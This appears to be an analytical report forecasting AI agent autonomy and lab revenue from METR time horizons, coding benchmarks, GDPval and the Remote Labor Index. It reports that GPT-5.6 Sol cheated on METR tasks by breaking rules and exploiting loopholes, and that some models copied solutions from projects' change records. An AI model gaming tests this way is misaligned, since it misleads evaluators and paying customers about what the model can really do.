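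In a year, the horizon multiplies by 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, by 8 if every four months, and by 17 if every 89 days.

Part of the early growth may have been easier to achieve than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

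That would be a reason to expect a slowdown once models passed 30 minutes, but growth has sped up so far. The horizon doubled about every five and a half months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a period that includes the easy part below 30 minutes. It doubled about every three and a half months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, when it was always above 30 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even at the low end of its margin of error, 5.3 hours, the horizon would have doubled every five months.

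### When would week-long tasks arrive?

If growth continues at a constant rate, the date for any task length is easy to calculate. A 40-hour task, a working week, is 12.9 times as long as Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so it takes 3.7 doublings. A month of work, 167 hours, takes 5.8. Multiplying by the doubling time and counting from March 2026 gives these dates:

| Task length at 80% success | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
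|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | July 2026 | August 2026 | End of 2026 |
| 40 hours | February 2027 | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| 167 hours | August 2027 | February 2028 | July 2029 |

If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every four months, they will reach week-long tasks in time for Anthropic's 2028 revenue target and month-long tasks early in 2028. If it doubles every seven months, they will reach week-long tasks in May 2028, leaving customers only a few months to start paying for that work, and month-long tasks after 2028. OpenAI seems to need agents that can finish day-long tasks for its 2027 target, and they will reach that length before 2027 at any of these rates.

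The 80% horizon is the better starting point because customers are more likely to pay for work that succeeds most of the time, and because that horizon, three hours, is well within the range of METR's tasks. If horizons double every four months, starting from the 50% horizon would make every date more than nine months earlier.

The starting figure is uncertain too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours, which would make the dates about six weeks earlier if horizons double every four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long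 or too short. At the same doubling rate, that would shift the dates by about five months in either direction.

He couldn't test one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

Since the spring, people have mostly estimated horizons from other test scores. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. His comparisons imply an index-based estimate of about nine hours for the 80% horizon of OpenAI's models in autumn 2026, close to the ten hours that the four-month pace gives for October. But the two estimates aren't independent, because the rule of thumb comes from the same models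 that METR measured.

### Will the pace hold?

Forecasters have recently underestimated this measure. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low guess of 15 hours and a high guess of 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Five weeks later, METR put Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, and by May it had listed Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that her January forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

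A broader panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expects much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys the panel, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Its median superforecaster said 2047. The panel defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An agent could finish month-long software projects two decades before it met that standard, so these dates conflict less with METR's trend than they appear to. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

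Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but said this figure was also very uncertain.

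If the growth of task horizons had sped up by the same factor, from doubling every four months to doubling every two, agents would have reached a horizon of 40 hours at 80% success by the end of October 2026. METR has not published such a result. But Anthropic's index doesn't measure task horizons, and the four-month figure may already include some of the speed-up.

There are other explanations for Anthropic's gains. Naam notes that the company was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't settle this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the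 evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

### Why the longest horizons are hard to measure

METR's suite has too few long tasks to tell the newest models apart. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those, with the rest based on estimates. METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable, and the error range for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

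GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June, shows how far a single number can move. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. Cheating here means breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole in it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR calculated the 50% horizon in different ways:

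| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR concluded that none of these figures is a "robust measurement" of what Sol can do, according to R&D World. The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

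The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three for estimating revenue, because a customer who pays for a working program hasn't received one if the program merely passes the tests. But the figure may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole hadn't been there. Under the same scoring rule, Sol has a shorter horizon than Mythos Preview had three months earlier, so METR's published results don't show that the 50% horizon grew between March and June.

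On 20 November 2026, METR published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks that a program can check is still exponential, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Progress on tasks that call for judgment is harder to see.

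In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design a new test for AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", while models of a year earlier were "clearly below" it. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR researcher Matt Putz expects it to stay difficult to establish trends for work like this.

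This matters for the second milestone, which includes planning software as well as writing it. Labs have improved their models' coding largely through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can easily check whether a program runs, but it may take months to find out whether it was the right program to build.

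### Do the horizons carry over to real work?

METR doesn't claim that an eight-hour horizon means an agent can do an employee's day of work. The people it times are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, although it found similar growth in the other areas it checked.

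The best evidence on real work comes from AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on tasks of different lengths that its own researchers had given them. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI updated its figures in November. From these, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools.

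The Epoch index would have predicted horizons 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Forecasters knew that METR's human times were too long for real work, but they had estimated the difference at up to tenfold.

Naam's stronger claim is that the horizon in OpenAI's data is growing slowly. In September he read the data as showing no growth during 2026. After the November update, he wrote instead that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown "dramatically more slowly" from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. If that's right, the gap is widening, and the dates in the extrapolation above are too early for real work, by a margin that grows each month.

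OpenAI's own summary sounds much more positive. In October 2026, its agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Both accounts can be true. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month gives a rough horizon at each level:

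| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. OpenAI's agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. This is a crude calculation from four percentages, and it extrapolates the 80% horizons to tasks far shorter than any in the data. The last 80% figure matches Naam's estimate partly by luck, since he adjusted the data and this calculation doesn't.

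OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The results also vary widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

If the 80% horizon on real work was 16 minutes in October 2026, an eight-hour task is 4.9 doublings away and a 40-hour task is 7.2. Even at the four-month pace, agents would reach the eight-hour task only in mid-2028 and the 40-hour task in early 2029. At the seven-month pace, they would reach the 40-hour task around the end of 2030. For customers, agents will probably reach these lengths between these dates and the ones from METR's tasks. Customers' employees know their own systems, as OpenAI's do, so an agent saves them less time than METR's figures suggest. But most business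 software is probably easier to write than the software behind a frontier model.

The slower dates would be a serious problem for OpenAI's target of $105 billion in 2027 and Anthropic's target for 2028 if customers paid only for long jobs that agents finish by themselves. But OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily, even though they have to check and correct the work, so the labs may be able to earn a lot from programmers before agents can reliably do a whole day's work.

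## How autonomous must coding agents become for coding revenue to keep growing?

Programmers already pay the labs a lot for agents that need supervision, but flat fees for such agents won't get Anthropic to its 2028 target. To earn $100 billion from coding at late-2026 prices, it would have to sell half the world's professional developers one or two finished changes each per working day, and more as prices fall. Agents can now produce such changes, but whether people will accept them at that rate is much less certain. When maintainers of well-known software projects reviewed changes that were written by models from 2024 and 2025 and had passed automated tests, they would have rejected about half.

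### Why coding came first

Like a programmer, a coding agent can find out whether a program works by running it. It runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, without waiting for a person to judge the result. An agent can't test a legal memo or a marketing plan this way. Quick test results also make coding the easiest kind of paid work to train models on.

Programming was fully digital long before AI. The code, the record of past changes, the bug reports and the tests are in files that an agent can read and edit. Most other office work is spread over meetings, email and software designed for people using a mouse.

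Developers are also expensive. If one costs an employer $100,000 a year, or about $54 an hour, an agent that costs $22 per task pays for itself by saving the developer 25 minutes, after subtracting the time spent checking its work.

### What a customer can hand over

Coding products differ in how much of the job the developer delegates to them. The dollar amounts below are typical subscription prices or come from calculations later in this section.

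| Level | What the agent does | What the developer still does | What the vendor can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Suggests the next few lines | Writes the program and accepts or rejects each suggestion | A small flat fee, about $20 a month |
| Supervised session | Edits files and runs tests | Watches, corrects and redirects | Up to about $200 a month, or by use |
| Finished change | Works alone from a written request | Reviews the result | By use or per change, perhaps $20 each |
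| Project over days | Plans, builds and tests something large | Sets the goal and the checks, and steps in when the process goes wrong | By use, possibly $100,000 or more |
| Ownership of a system | Keeps a program running and decides what to fix | Sets priorities and answers for the outcome | A yearly fee that competes with salaries |

Finished changes and projects correspond to the first two milestones. The number of developers limits sales of code completion and supervised sessions, while the time people have to check the work limits sales of finished changes and projects.

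### Where each level runs out

Multiplying the number of developers by what each might spend gives a rough revenue ceiling for each level. The ceilings below again assume that half of all professional developers, or 10.4 million to 18.3 million people, buy from Anthropic.

A finished code change has no standard price, but benchmark costs allow a rough estimate. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 hard tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 64.8% of them, and the full run cost about $4,700. If the testers ran each task five times, as the benchmark's makers appear to do, that is about $14 per attempt and $22 per successful attempt.

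| What each developer buys | Yearly spending per developer | Anthropic's revenue from half of all professional developers |
|---|---|---|
| Completion at $20 a month | $240 | $2.5–4.4 billion |
| Supervised sessions at $200 a month | $2,400 | $25–44 billion |
| One finished change per working day at $22 | $5,060 | $53–92 billion |
| Two finished changes per working day at $22 | $10,120 | $105–185 billion |

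Anthropic hasn't said how much of its 2028 revenue target should come from coding. If coding supplied half, about $100 billion, supervised sessions sold at a flat fee would bring in less than about $50 billion of it. If coding supplied only 18%, Claude Code's share of revenue in February 2026, those sessions could bring in the roughly $36 billion needed. But Anthropic would then need about $160 billion from other work, which it has much less experience selling.

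Revenue from flat session fees may already be near its limit. If half of Anthropic's roughly $68 billion in annual revenue came from coding, that $34 billion would fall in the middle of the range for supervised sessions, even though Anthropic doesn't have half of all developers. So some customers are probably paying far more than $200 a month per developer, which metered pricing allows. A company that spends $10 million a year, as about 250 of Anthropic's customers do, would need nearly 4,200 programmers at $2,400 a year each. Some employ that many, while others resell Claude inside their own products or use it for other work.

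For coding revenue to reach $100 billion a year, developers or their employers would have to spend an average of $5,500 to $9,600 per developer each year. That is 5.5% to 9.6% of the cost of a developer who costs $100,000 a year. An employer that capped AI spending at 5% of that cost would spend $5,000, just below the range. Many of the world's developers cost much less than $100,000, so the same amount would be a larger share of their pay, and employers in rich countries would probably have to spend well above the average.

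As prices fall, agents must become even more autonomous for coding revenue to keep growing. GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October, costs half as much per token (the chunk of text by which labs charge) as its predecessor. It solved 50.3% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 21.5% for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Terra's price per token is a quarter of Opus 5.5's. If it used as many tokens as Opus 5.5, a solved task would cost about $7, and each developer would have to accept three to six changes a day for coding to bring in $100 billion. OpenAI claims that Terra also needs less than a third as many tokens, in which case each developer would have to accept at least ten changes a day, more than the eight that one person can check at an hour each.

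OpenAI still recommends its more expensive models for the most complex coding, so labs can charge more for difficult work, but only until the next cheap model can do that work as well.

### Why older tests no longer settle the matter

For two years, SWE-bench Verified was the usual evidence that an agent could deliver a finished change. It consists of 500 real problems that users reported in 12 open-source projects. An agent gets a project's code and a description of the problem, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies the project's tests.

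OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that the problems or their solutions had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

That recommendation lasted about five months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so OpenAI audited the tasks and published the results in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI had AI agents investigate them, with a researcher making the final decision, and separately had five experienced engineers review each one. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27% of the benchmark),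 and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others were so loose that incomplete fixes passed.

The engineers thought loose tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The tests in the other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, mostly reject correct work, so a model that failed all of those tasks would score at most 75%. If the audit is right, models that reached 80% must have passed some of them by guessing the hidden requirements or remembering the answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

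The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That would make the highest possible score 76% to 85%, so the top models may already solve all the solvable tasks. A customer learns little from the score in either case.

Terminal-Bench has been revised often to try to keep it difficult as models improve. Version 2.1 had become too easy, with a top score of 87.6%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it (*Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 2026). When version 3.0 came out, the best models solved only about 34% of its 74 tasks. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents up to eight hours per task, according to the notes on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Two of the eight were removed because every model in the latest families solved them every time.

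In a copy of the leaderboard from late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 67.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. The top score has roughly doubled since version 3.0. Most of that gain is probably real, because the new version doesn't seem to be easier. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 20.8% on version 3.0 and 21.5% on version 4.0.

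On this 66-task test, first and third place are about two tasks apart, and Snorkel AI's margin of error for Opus 5.5 is 3.1 points. Four companies therefore have models whose scores are too close to rank, which makes it hard for any of them to charge a premium.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Automated tests show only that a change does what the tests check. In a real project, a maintainer reads each proposed change (a pull request, or PR) and decides whether to merge it into the main code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes were solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

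METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them, so METR scaled up the models' scores to match, counting a 34% acceptance rate as 50% success. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automatic ones, and about half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

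Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a change after comments. Better instructions would probably fix many of the complaints. But the tasks were small, and the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, far fewer than a day-long task would. The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly than the automatic ones, though this depends on which models METR includes.

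A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, tests whether a maintainer would approve an AI model's code. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. A solution gets zero if it fails any requirement that would make a maintainer reject it. Otherwise it earns points for quality, and another AI model awards some of those points (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best average score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

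In one task, a program printed warnings in many places and the agent had to route all of them through a single new function. Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the rest the old way. The result looked the same on the screen, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the rest of each long warning would still go to the old place. A reviewer has to consider future changes to the program to catch this.

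These scores are probably out of date. Opus 4.8 solved 21.1% of Terminal-Bench 3.0, and Opus 5.5 solves about 65% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a similar benchmark. Cognition has since moved to a second version of FrontierCode with 132 tasks.

Scores are lower on tests of the judgment that owning a system requires. The leaderboards published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB* include sudo L7, a set of 60 tasks named after a rank for very senior engineers at large technology companies. Agents must choose designs, find hidden risks and recognize when correct code is still the wrong thing to release. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, Opus 5.5 45.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33.9%. A company wouldn't put an agent in charge of a payment system if its judgment was right, at best, about half the time. These models are recent, but Surge AI sells data for training models, so it benefits from tests that models fail.

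### What the labs do with their own agents

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, and Google has put its own share at 75%. These self-reported figures show that agents write most new code at both companies, but they don't measure how much autonomy engineers give the agents. An engineer who corrects an agent all day and one who only approves finished changes would both report that AI wrote nearly all their code. The share also has little room left to grow, so it can't show further progress toward autonomy.

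The best-documented example of a larger job is the rewrite of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

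Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which turned them into a written guide. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others that hadn't seen its reasoning looked for mistakes. The first full run went wrong within two minutes because the copies kept undoing each other's work, so he had the instructions changed and started again.

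Translating Bun into Rust took only about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but the resulting code did not run. Claude needed about 12 hours to fix about 1,600 compilation errors, and most of the remaining time went into passing Bun's tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When they kept making the same kind of mistake, he changed their instructions and let them fix the code.

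The new version introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed, and removed 128 old ones. It works well enough that Claude Code has run on it since June. Willison (2026) checked this independently by searching his installed copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files.

Few projects are this easy to hand over. The old program fully described what the new one should do, and Bun's tests, which make about a million checks, were written in a third language, so they worked without changes. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that was not yet on sale to the public. The estimate of three engineers for a year is his own and will probably never be tested.

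### Will cheaper software mean more spending?

Optimists expect companies to order far more software once it costs less. Bun's rewrite supports this view, because Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on it and would have kept fixing memory errors one at a time. So the $165,000 of computing paid for work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, rather than replacing anyone's salary. The rewrite also led to more work. A program now feeds unusual inputs to Bun around the clock and sends any failures to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review.

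Anthropic would need to sell about 600,000 projects of Bun's size a year, at $165,000 each, to earn $100 billion. The tokens that the rewrite used would cost about $13,000 at GPT-6.1 Terra's prices, 92% less. A pre-release version of Fable 5 did the rewrite, and Terra scores much higher on Terminal-Bench than Fable 5 did on the similar version 3.0. At $13,000 each, Anthropic would need to sell 7.7 million such projects a year. Demand can grow that much only if companies find many more uses for agents than translating old programs, which each company needs to do at most once.

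The pessimistic view is that people can't specify and check that much software. The Bun rewrite added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to read closely, so Sumner read a sample and relied on the tests and on the agents that reviewed each other's code. A company that wants a new product has no old program to compare it with. Someone has to decide what it should do, write tests for that, and notice when the software passes them but isn't what customers wanted. Cheaper tokens don't shorten this work, and may lengthen it if agents write more code that needs checking.

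Both views describe part of the market. Security fixes, upgrades and translations already have a way to check the result, so spending on them can grow quickly with agents at about their present level. New features are harder, and review time matters more than price for them. If better agents and automatic checks cut the review of a change from an hour to 15 minutes, a developer who did nothing else could approve 32 changes a day. At that rate, coding revenue could reach $100 billion even at Terra's prices, if employers had enough work to order.

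## How do agents score on work that people are paid for?

A person usually has to judge whether a sales forecast, a contract or a floor plan is good enough to pay for, because nobody can test it by running it like code. Two tests published in late 2025 compare AI models' work with that of paid professionals. OpenAI's GDPval consists mostly of reports, spreadsheets and similar files. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of freelance projects, many of them in design, video or 3D modeling.

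In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks but on 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Most of the difference is probably due to the kind of work. On tasks like GDPval's, letting the model try first would save a customer more than half the cost of the job, even after paying someone to check the result. On the freelance projects, it would cost more than hiring the freelancer, even with the best model on the Remote Labor Index.

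### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, including software developers, compliance officers and real estate brokers. Within each sector, it uses the occupations with the highest total earnings among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital, as classified by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

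The researchers then hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, accepting fewer than one in ten applicants. Each professional wrote tasks from their own work. A task has a written request, usually some reference files, and the finished product the professional made. One retail executive said the tasks mirrored regular work such as revenue forecasts and presentations for major retailers. Reviewers checked each task five times on average.

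OpenAI published 220 of the full test's 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and its scores come from those 220. These tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, though half take five hours or less.

The model gets the request and files all at once and has to return a finished product without asking questions. Then another professional from the same occupation looks at the request and files and ranks two or more unlabeled products. Each comparison takes over an hour. Each model tried each task three times, and three professionals graded each attempt.

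The graders could sometimes guess which piece of work came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. GPT-5 scored about 39% and the older GPT-4o about 12%. Scores have roughly doubled since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

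### What a win-or-tie rate means

Graders only decide which product is better, so a model can win with a flawed report if the professional's report has worse flaws. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% therefore doesn't mean that it can do 84.9% of office work, or that 84.9% of its products were correct.

A product that loses can still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to re-rate the products with which GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 23% put GPT-5's product ahead. Most of the rest were "acceptable but subpar". If only the "bad" and "catastrophic" products were unusable, GPT-5 produced usable work on about 82% of tasks, twice its win-or-tie rate.

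Appearance also affects the scores. Much of Opus 4.1's lead came from document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), PDF, Excel and "other" files make up over 80% of the products, and models lag far behind professionals when the product is plain text. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points when OpenAI told it to check its work more carefully, especially the layout. Clients care about layout, but a customer who needs the right answer should probably discount the scores a little.

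### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of projects that clients had already commissioned. It starts from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and excludes projects that require physical labor, involve talking to the client, take a long time to evaluate (such as improving a website's search ranking) or are hard to inspect in a web browser.

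The researchers then bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers, paying $41 per project on average, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories. Each project has a written brief, the client's files and the product the freelancer delivered. A few dozen projects came from other sources, such as professionals who had published their work online.

The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average is much higher, at 28.9 hours, because some projects took more than 100 hours. All the projects together are worth $143,991, or $600 each. (The published average price is slightly higher, at $633.)

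In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They grade it as not acceptable, as good as the freelancer's, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects that get one of the two higher grades. Three evaluators vote on each project, and they agree 94.4% of the time.

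When the test came out, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Of the failed projects, 45.6% failed for poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% for missing parts, such as the end of a video. Most of the successes involved editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports or looking up data.

The best score has since risen about sixfold:

| Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
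|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best in July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

Part of this rise comes from giving the agents more resources. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the budget is $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The newer agents also have up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticizes the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. Customers can buy most of these resources too, so the higher scores are relevant to revenue, but they overstate how much the models themselves improved.

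### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one test and 6% on the other

Both tests count a product as a success if it is at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index know which product came from a freelancer, which may make them harsher. They also ask whether a client would accept the work, but GPT-5 would have scored higher on GDPval if graders had asked only whether its products were usable. A stricter standard therefore can't explain much of the difference in scores.

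File types matter much more. An agent can produce a spreadsheet or a report by writing code and text, which models do well. For a ring, a building or an animated advertisement, it has to make something that looks right and behaves properly in professional software. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models', but the prongs that hold the stone looked crude. Another client wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's projects on its page and would accept none of them as finished work.

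Task length is a weaker explanation. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and worse on longer ones, but on the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models can't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, yet agents finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. METR's task horizons depend on longer tasks being harder, so they can't predict how agents will do on such varied work.

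Missing context doesn't explain the difference either, because both tests come with a brief containing what a person would need. Most real jobs don't. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. GDPval also excludes tasks that need proprietary software, personal data or conversations with colleagues.

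Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to rise along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI can do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

GDPval is the better guide to the general office work in the third milestone, since most office workers produce documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index suggests that labs will earn much less, at least for now, from architecture, animation and other visual work.

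### What the scores are worth in money

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what a customer saves by letting a model try each task once. A professional checks the result and does the job from scratch if it isn't good enough. The average cost is then:

model's cost + cost of checking + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing the job by hand

On GDPval, a task costs $361 on average to do by hand, at the median wage for each occupation, and $86 to check when a model does it. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task and won or tied against the human expert 39% of the time. If a person redid the tasks it lost, the average cost would be $307, a saving of 15%. GPT-4o won or tied 12.5% of the time, so using it the same way would have cost more than doing every task by hand.

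GPT-5.5 does much better, with 84.9%. Its cost per task isn't public, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured about $7 per task for the newer GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks. If GPT-5.5 also cost $7 per task, the average GDPval task would cost $148 in total, a saving of 59%.

The same calculation for the Remote Labor Index requires a guess at the cost of checking. If checking costs the same share of the price as it does on GDPval, it costs about $143 per project.

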